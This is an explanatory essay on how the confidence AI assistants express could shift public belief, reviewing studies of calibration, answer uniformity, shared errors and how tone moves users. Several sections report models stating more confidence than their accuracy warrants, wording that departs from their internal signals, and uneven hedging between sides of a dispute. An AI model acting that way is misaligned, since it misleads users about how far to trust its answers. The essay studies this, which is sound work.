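# How the confidence expressed by AI assistants could shift public belief

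## Confidence, hedging and public belief

Suppose that in one month several million people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude whether social media makes teenagers depressed, a question on which both researchers and the public disagree. They phrase the question in many ways but get similar replies, with the same main claim, roughly the same evidence and the same level of confidence. If the replies are a little too confident or too cautious, all of these people read the same overstatement or understatement. This could happen even if every sentence in the replies were defensible, because readers learn from how sure an answer sounds as well as from what it asserts.

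A *confidence expression* is any wording or number by which an assistant conveys how sure it is of a claim. Here is one claim at three levels of confidence:

- Social media might make teenagers more depressed, but I am not sure.
- Social media makes teenagers more depressed.
- Social media definitely makes teenagers more depressed, and there is no real doubt about it.

The first answer contains two *hedges* ("might" and "I am not sure"), which are words or phrases that lower the expressed confidence. The second is a *plain statement*, with neither a hedge nor a phrase that stresses certainty. The third adds two phrases that stress certainty. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and language models express doubt, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out that a plain statement such as "Mo will pass the exam" already expresses some confidence. A reader of the second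 answer cannot tell whether it lacks a hedge because the evidence is strong or because the assistant rarely hedges.

Hedges are also vague. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The interpretation also depends on context, and people take "possible" deafness to be more likely than "possible" insomnia even when the two conditions are equally common. People often hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone senior, so they may say "might" without any real doubt. Percentages seem more precise, but speakers usually round them and some listeners misread them.

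*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. Ulmer and colleagues write perfect calibration as p(y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂, where ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct answer and p̂ is the stated confidence. If an assistant states 70% confidence in each of 1,000 claims, it is calibrated at that level if 700 are true. If 850 are true, it expressed too little confidence, and if 550 are true, it expressed too much. *Over-hedging* means expressing less confidence than the evidence warrants, and *under-hedging* means expressing more.

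Calibration is measured across a set of claims, and an assistant can be well calibrated and still over-hedge. If exactly half the claims in a set are true, an assistant that answers "50% likely" to every one is perfectly calibrated, yet it over-hedges on each true claim for which the evidence is strong. Calibration is harder to measure when an assistant expresses its confidence in words, because researchers must first turn a word like "probably" into a number, usually with the help of ratings from human readers. Real assistants can be poorly calibrated. Ulmer and colleagues measured calibration errors of up to 44% among five commercial models.

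### Stance and strength

A person's view of a claim has a *stance*, which is the side they take, and a *strength*, which is how firmly they take it. A yes-or-no poll measures only stance. The invented figures below show how much such a poll can miss. In this example, one hundred people estimate how likely it is that social media makes teenagers more depressed, before and after reading an assistant's confident answer that it does.

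| Group | People | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubters | 30 | 30% | 40% |
| Mild believers | 50 | 60% | 80% |
| Firm believers | 20 | 85% | 95% |

Nobody has changed sides, so a yes-or-no poll would show 70 people leaning towards the claim and 30 against it both before and after. But the average estimate has risen from 56% to 71%. The average strength of belief, measured as distance from 50%, has risen from 18 points to 27, even though the doubters have become less firm. The number of people who think the claim at least 80% likely has gone from 20 to 70. That last change could matter a good deal, because people tend to act on a belief only once they are fairly sure of it. For example, a parent who thinks the claim 60% likely may let a child keep their phone, but may take it away at 80%.

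A heavily hedged answer could instead draw people's confidence in a claim towards 50%, again without changing whether they think it is more likely true than false. Neither shift is good or bad in itself. If the evidence for the claim is strong, for example, a public that believes it more confidently is better informed.

### Three kinds of contested question

A question is *contested* if the public is divided on it, whether or not experts agree. How much an assistant should hedge depends on why the question is contested.

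Experts regard some of these questions as settled. Human activity is warming the climate, and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella does not cause autism, although many people believe otherwise. An assistant should usually state such claims plainly, with almost no hedging, because claims with this much support nearly always hold up. Answering "some scientists think so" is over-hedging, and it risks *false balance*, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion favours one. Experts have occasionally been wrong about things they thought settled, but calibration allows for that. An assistant that is 98% sure of each of a hundred such claims should expect about two of them to be wrong.

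The evidence leaves other questions open, such as whether social media makes teenagers depressed or how many jobs a large rise in the minimum wage would eliminate. These questions have true answers, but the studies conflict or are too weak to reveal them. The right level of confidence is intermediate, and a useful answer also explains why the evidence is inconclusive. Assistants can still be well or poorly calibrated on such questions, but measuring this is slow because the truth may take decades to emerge. Researchers can instead test assistants on questions with known answers, but Ulmer and colleagues found that the subject and the course of the conversation heavily influenced how the commercial models expressed uncertainty. Good calibration on quiz questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on the minimum wage.

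Other questions depend on values, such as whether abortion should be legal or how much a rich country owes to refugees. Calibration compares stated confidence with the share of claims that turn out true, so it has no direct meaning for these questions, because no observation can show that a verdict on abortion is true. Many philosophers hold that moral claims are still true or false, but they have no agreed set of answers for scoring an assistant. The right amount of hedging therefore has to mean something else here. It might mean describing the main positions accurately, or not presenting a verdict as a fact. These are standards of fairness and restraint, and people disagree about them too. Hardly anyone wants an assistant to hedge on whether slavery was wrong, which suggests that the case for restraint depends on public disagreement and has little to do with whether the question is a moral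 one.

Many questions mix evidence and values. The debate over the death penalty, for example, involves both the empirical question of whether it deters murder and the moral question of whether a state may execute people. An assistant can give a calibrated answer to the first and still decline to take a side on the second. If it hedges equally on both, the user will be left with a poor idea of what researchers know. People also disagree about whether particular questions are matters of evidence or values, and an assistant's wording implies a position on this whether or not its developers intended one.

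### How many people ask, and what they ask about

By late September 2026, OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. In late October, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Such counts probably overstate the number of people. OpenAI's researchers explained in 2025 that the company counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts or two devices could be counted twice; Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* adds that nobody outside the company knows whether it still uses this method. The analytics firm Sensor Tower, which applied the same method to every app, estimated that in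 May 2026 ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million (Google's own figure that month was 900 million) and Claude 245 million, according to The News in Data.

In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD's AI team estimates from web traffic that the share of the population using chatbots rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026, on average across 37 countries. More than half of people aged 25 to 34 used one, against about 8% of those aged 65 and over. These estimates leave out phone apps and people who see AI answers without looking for them, such as in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Google says AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users (PC Gamer, *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*).

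A few companies account for most use of AI assistants. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's compilation of traffic estimates, gives ChatGPT 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest assistants in October 2026, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. ChatGPT's share fell from 73.1% a year earlier, but the three assistants' combined share rose from about 89% to 93%. The comparison omits Meta AI, which sits inside Meta's own apps, and Chinese assistants such as Doubao, so the true shares are lower. ChatGPT had a larger share, 76.85%, of the visits that chatbots sent to other websites in April 2026, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026). Momentic puts ChatGPT at 68.2% in the United Kingdom but slightly behind Gemini in Italy, so a tendency specific to one assistant would reach more people in some countries than in others.

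Most people do not use assistants for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents reported using a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year before, and only 1% called it their main source. The University of Oxford describes the survey as an online poll of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It was also higher among people who placed themselves very far to the left (16%) or very far to the right (15%). The growth came mainly from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. Across 45 markets, 42% of people who used chatbots for news asked follow-up questions, and 33% asked the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source was.

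*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible British voters just after the general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used them to look into current affairs or political issues before the vote, which is about 13% of all eligible voters. A separate question about sources of political information over the previous four weeks produced a lower figure, 9%. Among chatbot users, 18.3% had asked about personal issues such as health and relationships. Chatbot use has grown a great deal since then, but the flat British figures for news suggest that political use has not grown in proportion.

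If even one in 500 of ChatGPT's weekly users asks about teenagers and social media, about 2.4 million accounts receive an answer that week.

### What sets an assistant apart

Newspapers have long reached millions of readers with identical words, but they print those words in public, where rivals and experts can object, and most readers have some idea of the paper's leanings. Doctors and teachers answer in private and fit the answer to the person who asked, but each advises a few thousand people at most. Some are too cautious and others too sure, and across a whole country much of that cancels out.

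An AI assistant can reach as many people as a newspaper, but it answers each user's question privately, as a doctor does. Hardly anyone else sees the reply, so other readers don't write in to correct an overconfident answer. The habit behind that answer is much the same for every user, because one company trained the assistant. This leads to *shared error*, a mistake that many people make in the same direction because they used the same or similar sources, and such errors don't cancel out. The company can also change the habit for all its users with one update, while a medical association has no comparable way to change how its members talk to patients.

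School textbooks, news agencies and Wikipedia also put near-identical wording in front of millions of people, and societies have lived with the errors in them, so the novelty of AI assistants is easy to exaggerate. But those texts are open to inspection, and an editor who finds an overstatement in an encyclopedia can correct it for the next reader. Assistants' private answers give critics much less to examine. Their wording also varies somewhat between users, and the more it varies, the weaker the comparison with a mass-circulation text becomes.

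The wording of AI assistants could shift public belief in several steps. Training makes assistants habitually sound sure or unsure, and these habits change what individual users believe or how strongly they believe it. Users seldom correct for them, partly because they cannot check the reasons behind an answer. Shifts in the same direction then add up across the public, spread further as people talk and write, and reach later assistants through the text companies train them on.

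## How sure assistants sound, and how alike they are

An assistant may express too much or too little confidence because of the text it learned from, the answers its developer rewarded or the style its developer chose. Some of these causes affect several companies' assistants in much the same way.

### Where expressed confidence comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and it picks up people's confidence expressions from that text. These vary with the kind of writing. Ulmer and colleagues searched several collections of text and found that "100%" was especially common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who were absolutely certain, while "50%" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Hedges and other expressions that were more frequent in these collections also tended to be more frequent in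 the answers of commercial models, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. Companies do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot trace a particular "probably" to its source. But the pattern suggests that an assistant may hedge partly because people who write about the subject usually hedge, however strong the evidence for a particular claim.

Developers next train the model on example conversations. Ulmer and colleagues checked four public sets of these examples. In three of them, phrases that stress certainty outnumbered hedges, though many phrases were ambiguous.

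Preference training usually follows. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce answers that score highly. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, reward models scored plain statements higher than ones that stressed certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores. Such training would favour "Social media makes teenagers more depressed" over both the hedged and the emphatic version, whatever the evidence. The review also describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify the articles that news excerpts came from. ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies.

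One study in the review found, however, that preference training improved the calibration of the percentages that models state when asked. An assistant may therefore give a sensible percentage on request and still leave the doubt out of an ordinary answer. This difference matters for what follows because researchers have mostly measured percentages.

Developers also train many recent models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reward does not distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess, so a model can become more accurate and worse calibrated at the same time. One remedy is to make the model state the probability p that its answer is right and subtract a penalty of (p − y)² from the reward, where y is 1 if the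 answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of this penalty over many answers is the *Brier score*. If the model's true chance of being right is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is smallest when p equals q. A model that is right 70% of the time would incur an average penalty of 0.21 by stating 70%, and 0.30 by stating 100%.

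A developer can also decide how much an assistant hedges, and changing it takes little training. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-14B, for engaging directly with political requests and for treating opposing sides alike. They used only about 500 prompts for each aim. The model's helpfulness score, which falls when it refuses, hedges heavily or sets out both sides without a conclusion, rose from 52% to 95%. A company could probably make its assistant more cautious with as little training.

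There is indirect evidence that companies make such choices. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short handwritten texts about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, got 25% of the matches right and stated 86% confidence on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about two years later, got 63% right and stated 64% confidence. It also declined to guess in 15 sessions across the study. Lee considers this consistent with deliberate training for calibration. General progress in AI does not explain it well, because DeepSeek V4, a recent model from a Chinese company, got 23% right and stated 88% confidence. Such measurements are a useful check on developers' written rules for their models, which describe only how the developers intend the models to sound.

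### When the wording departs from the internal state

A model's stated confidence can also differ from what researchers can infer from its internal activity. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast world events. They left the model unchanged and trained a *probe* to predict whether each forecast would turn out right. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers passing through a model's layers.

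The forecaster stated about 50% confidence on average and was right about 37% of the time. It did worst at the top of the scale. When it stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. To summarise such gaps, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

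Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Perfect calibration gives zero. The forecaster's stated probabilities had an error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Sarfati and colleagues found larger gaps in two general-purpose Chinese models. The probe reduced the error from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air.

The results fall short of showing that the models accurately track their own uncertainty and conceal it. In the forecaster, the stated probability separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong forecast, each measure gives the right one the higher score about 76% of the time. The stated numbers therefore held about as much information as the probe's, but on a distorted scale. The probe had also learned its scale from thousands of answers already marked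 right or wrong. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues used such marked answers to correct the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration, and the corrected numbers were slightly better calibrated than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). For GLM-4.5-Air, however, the probe was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so that model's stated confidence did leave out some of the information in its internal activity.

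Two other results from the study suggest that stated confidence responds too little to signs of doubt. When the researchers made the forecaster choose its words more randomly, the share of its repeated answers to the same question that matched the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, yet its stated confidence stayed near 50%. A larger version of the forecaster stated almost the same confidence whether or not it first wrote out its reasoning. A long explanation before a percentage is therefore weak evidence that the model worked the percentage out from it.

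A probe needs access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers cannot run this test on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. They can only compare how confident those assistants say they are with how often they are right.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publicly registering their analysis plan. The sets included trivia, science questions, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from a law school admission test. Across all six, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right.

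That average combines errors in opposite directions. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they were right 59% of the time. All but the smallest model were underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for them. To test the effect of difficulty directly, Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at death. They also asked for the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the true probability from official US life tables. For guesses within one year, the hardest version, the models gave an average probability of 34%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

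People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence varies too little with difficulty. If a model's stated confidence is always between 70% and 95%, it will be too high for questions the model gets right half the time and too low for questions it almost never gets wrong. If this carries over to contested questions, assistants would tend to hedge too much where experts consider the matter settled, as with vaccines and autism, and too little where the evidence is open, as with the minimum wage. Michael and colleagues did not test such questions, so this is only a prediction.

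Models that write out their reasoning were better calibrated on the lifespan questions. The five in the study averaged 53.5% stated confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the six others averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. The worst calibrated, Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 3, had 80% stated confidence and 53% accuracy.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, also found errors in both directions. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private so that no model could have trained on them, and put them to 15 models three times. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better).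 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, mainly because it was far too confident on the spatial and book questions.

Claude Opus 4.6 understated its confidence in all four categories. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the stronger models often stated 25% confidence, the figure for a pure guess, but were right considerably more often than that. This over-hedging is easy to overlook because researchers worry mostly about overconfidence. Calibration can also differ greatly between one company's products, as it did between the two Gemini models, so a user who moves to a cheaper or faster version may get a different level of confidence without realising it.

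In Lee's study, average stated confidence across the main versions of the task ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model stayed fairly close to its average, with standard deviations between 5 and 13 points, and the variation was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12), near zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14), Grok 4.5 (−0.21) and GPT-4o (−0.27). Lee concludes that stated confidence reflects the model more than the item.

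The three texts were all on one topic, though, so there was little difference in difficulty for the models' confidence to reflect. Lee presents the work as a case study, and chose the texts because the 17-year-old's was the most formal and hedged, a style that misled most of the models. Michael and colleagues used much more varied questions and found that higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy.

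A model's confidence also changes with the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested several of the same models on reading charts and on answering finance and insurance questions from a folder of documents. Together with Lee's results, these tests give three comparisons of the same two models.

| Task | Claude Fable 5: stated confidence / correct | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated confidence / correct |
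|---|---|---|
| Matching texts to writers, with no background given (Lee) | 67% / 94% | 64% / 63% |
| Reading charts (Sánchez) | 89% / 97% | 98% / 97% |
| Finance questions, relevant documents only (Sánchez) | 92% / 89% | 98% / 83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less confident than Fable 5 about the texts but more confident on the other two tasks. On the finance questions, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, right or wrong. The two researchers worded their prompts differently, which may explain some of the change. Still, Lee's results alone are not enough to tell which model sounds surer in general.

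All of these studies used questions with known answers and required the models to give a number. Most accessed the models through companies' interfaces for programmers. Lee notes that the consumer versions may have extra instructions and training that change how they behave.

### Whether assistants give the same answer

If assistants differ in their mistakes and habits, the effects on public belief may partly cancel out. Assistants could be alike in their answers, their errors or the confidence they express, but being alike in one of these ways doesn't guarantee being alike in the others. For example, two assistants might both say that social media makes teenagers depressed. If that is false, they have made the same error, even if one expressed 60% confidence and the other 90%.

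The best-known evidence that assistants give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had put to a chatbot, picked 100 and had every model answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers with a standard tool that converts each text into numbers representing its meaning and gives texts with similar meanings a similarity score close to 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

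Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores overstate the similarity. Any two sensible answers to one request share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they will score higher than answers to unrelated requests, which score close to 0.1 and were the baseline Jiang and colleagues used. Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so a shared request doesn't explain all of their similarity. People have called time a river since antiquity, however, and there was no human comparison group to show whether their answers would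 be less alike.

The re-evaluation also corrected the description of the time metaphors, finding one dominant idea and some rare ones rather than two clusters. In the answers from 43 models that the original team shared, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving, which is at least as uniform as two clusters. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for something original or unexpected, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Few people who ask about teenagers and social media would think to request an unusual answer.

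In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers and counted exact matches, which avoided the problem of measuring similarity. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all replies. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them. The 87 models from major companies were at least as uniform as the full set, so small or unusual models did not cause this. Among open models with published intermediate versions, most of the convergence came with training on example conversations, which suggests that similar training methods can make different companies' models alike.

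The choice of which points to emphasise is closer to public belief than naming trees is. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, took 120 web documents that people had highlighted for their own purposes and asked 18 models to rank the sentences by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, where each reader or model picked 14, two readers shared about 4 picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared about 9. Some of this overlap arises because readers and models all favour sentences in certain positions. After allowing for position and length, a typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed 5.1 times as much. Part of the difference came from the method, which took each model's top-ranked sentences but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Treating both the same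 way halved the gap.

Agreement between models has also grown. Two models from 2024 agreed 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. An assistant summarising the research on social media has to make similar choices about what matters, so people who consult two leading assistants may see much the same selection of evidence.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that every model it tested (27, according to Parikh's summary) produced a less varied set of claims than a basic web search, although variety had generally increased over time. On topics specific to one country, the models drew more on knowledge in English than on knowledge in the local language. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested models in two domains where many answers are valid and found that leading models often repeated a small,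 standard subset of those answers.

The evidence that assistants give similar answers is therefore fairly strong, at least for open-ended requests and for which points they include. None of these studies tested whether leading assistants take the same side on a broad set of contested factual questions. Accurate assistants should all give the same answer when the evidence settles a question, so agreement would not be a fault in itself.

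### Whether assistants make the same errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Spiro defined a model's error as its stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, averaging 0.77, and Spiro describes the three models as in effect "a single oracle with noise". Some of the models' training data may have included the outcomes, but the average was still 0.78 without the questions where this seemed likely.

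However, this measure makes a high correlation hard to avoid. The outcome is the same for every model, so it pushes all their errors in the same direction even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two forecasters guess at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error and the guess contributes 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than the three models' 0.77. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from earlier work. A fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same questions, scored in the same way.

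A better sign of shared error in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Someone who switched models would have met the same bias, only stronger or weaker.

Sánchez's study tested six newer models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies Zhipu and Alibaba, on 41 finance and insurance questions with irrelevant documents mixed in. It recorded only whether each answer was right, which avoids the problem with Spiro's measure. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43. For 47% of the questions that at least one model got wrong, four or more of the six were wrong. But the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of how the models wrote them. Under a provisional rescoring, the correlation fell to 0.21 and that share fell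 to 14%. Some questions are also harder for every model, which would produce a positive correlation even if the models had no common source of error.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe also cite Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes on multiple-choice tests became more alike as the models became more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. So assistants from different companies do share some errors, but it is uncertain how many, and nobody can yet count errors on open questions such as the minimum wage.

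### Whether assistants express the same confidence

Assistants differ more in their confidence than in their answers. In Lee's study, the most and least confident models were 26 points apart. In Sánchez's chart test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were equally accurate, but their stated confidence was 98% and 89%, respectively.

Phan and colleagues provide the closest measurement for political topics. They asked models to argue for and against matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or gun control and gun rights. The helpfulness scores of seven leading models ranged from 64% to 88%, which suggests that some hedge, refuse or describe both sides much more often than others. Two xAI models, Grok 4.1 Fast (88%) and Grok 4.3 (72%), differed almost as much as models from different companies. The score is only a rough guide to how often a model presents opposing views unprompted, because it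 mixes hedging with other kinds of unhelpfulness and a language model assigned it.

Phan and colleagues also found that a model may hedge more on one side of a dispute than on the other. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered narrower criticisms with more qualifications. The leading models scored between 25% and 47% on a measure of how evenly they treated such pairs of requests, where 100% would mean no detectable difference. Uneven hedging could shift belief on a contested question even if the model's average confidence were about right.

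One assistant's confidence can also vary between users. Ulmer and colleagues asked commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined settings. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When the models had to answer as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The review also cites a study in which the user's own uncertainty influenced the model's. Two people who ask ChatGPT about social media and depression may therefore get the same claim with different degrees of confidence, depending on how they ask.

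Models share some errors of confidence. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, the models generally overstated their confidence on hard questions and understated it on easy ones. In Sánchez's harder finance test, the six models stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers, or for about half under the provisional rescoring. If assistants treat contested questions the same way, switching assistants would change how much confidence is overstated but would seldom lead to understatement.

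That remains untested for the wording most users see. A direct test would ask the main consumer assistants about the same contested factual claims, without requesting a percentage, and count how often each hedges, states the claim plainly or stresses certainty. It would also need repeated trials with differently worded questions, to separate an assistant's general habit from its reaction to a particular user.

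## How an assistant's wording changes one user's belief and confidence

To measure how an assistant's tone affects a user, researchers have to vary how sure the answer sounds while keeping the claim and evidence the same. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, did this for facts and opinions, and measured users' stance separately from how strongly they held it. Most other experiments have measured how much people trust an answer or how sure they become of their own judgment.

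### The same answer in three tones

Wu and colleagues recruited 320 American adults online and analysed the answers of 304. Each person rated 12 factual claims, such as one about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and 12 opinions from a Reddit forum where people post their views for others to challenge. Participants first rated each claim or opinion on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100% (certainly true, or complete agreement). They had to lean one way because the slider could not rest at 50%. They then read an AI-written answer and rated the item again, with their first rating still marked on the scale. The AI was always right on the factual claims, though nobody told the participants this. On the opinions, it supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half.

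The answers varied in detail and in tone. A brief answer gave one source and one fact, while a detailed one gave at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. The hedged version used phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "might", and the emphatic version used phrases that stress certainty, such as "undoubtedly". The third version, which Wu and colleagues call "medium confidence", made plain statements, without emphatic phrases or hedges like "probably". The language model wrote this way by default, so the medium condition shows the effect of an assistant's ordinary wording.

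To separate stance from strength, the researchers subtracted 50 from each rating, which gives a scale from −50 to 50. The sign is the person's stance, and the distance from zero is its strength. Let x_i be the belief before the answer, x_p the belief after it, and a the AI's stance (1 if it supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it). The two measures are:

belief switch = 1 if x_p · x_i < 0, and 0 otherwise

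belief shift = a · (x_p − x_i)

A switch is any change of sides, including a change away from the AI's side. The shift is the number of points a person moved towards the AI's side, negative if they moved away. Someone who goes from 40% to 65% after a supportive answer has switched and shifted by 25 points. Someone who goes from 60% to 80% has shifted by 20 points without switching.

| Tone of the answer | Average shift towards the AI | Switching, compared with hedged answers | Share of ratings that moved away from the AI |
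|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | n/a | 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 points | More common | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | No clear difference | 17.5% |

(Wu and colleagues print 45.1% for the last figure, but their counts, 425 of about 2,430 ratings, give 17.5%.)

Hedging reduced the average shift by about a third, but people who read "I'm not sure, but" still moved 10.6 points towards the AI's side. Plain wording roughly doubled the odds of a switch compared with hedged wording. Emphatic wording had no statistically detectable effect on switching, although it produced a larger average shift than hedging.

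The comparison between plain and emphatic answers is less certain. The researchers tested each against hedged answers but not against each other. The two estimates differ by 2.4 points, with a standard error of roughly 1.2, so the gap is only just larger than chance would easily produce. The experiment gives good evidence that phrases like "undoubtedly" don't make a plain statement more influential, and weaker evidence that they make it less influential.

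Few people moved by the average amount. Most shifts were between 0 and 25 points, with a second cluster around 50 points among people who had changed sides. Most often, people changed only how strongly they held their view. They became firmer in a view the AI shared in 28.7% of cases and held an opposing view less firmly in 9.0%. They switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, did not move in 22.1%, and moved away from the AI in the remaining 19.3%.

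Detail mattered about as much as tone. Detailed answers more than doubled the odds of a switch and added an estimated 3.7 points to the shift, while plain wording added an estimated 5.8 points. The two did not interact significantly, so an assistant that hedges but lists several sources and statistics may move people nearly as much as one that states its claim plainly with a single source.

People shifted more on factual claims (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9), and more when their first rating was near the middle of the scale. The share of ratings on the AI's side rose from 63.3% to 80.0% for factual claims. It also rose for opinions, which had no right answer, from 50.0% to 65.2%.

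Preference training tends to reward plain statements, so it favours the tone that moved people most. Whether that is harmful depends on the claim. In the factual half of this experiment, every hedged answer was correct and sourced, so the hedging was excessive and greater influence meant more people believing the truth. The experiment cannot show what plain wording does when the AI is wrong.

### How far users trust the answer

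Earlier experiments included wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that a language model had answered an exam or trivia question correctly. The questions were difficult, so most participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

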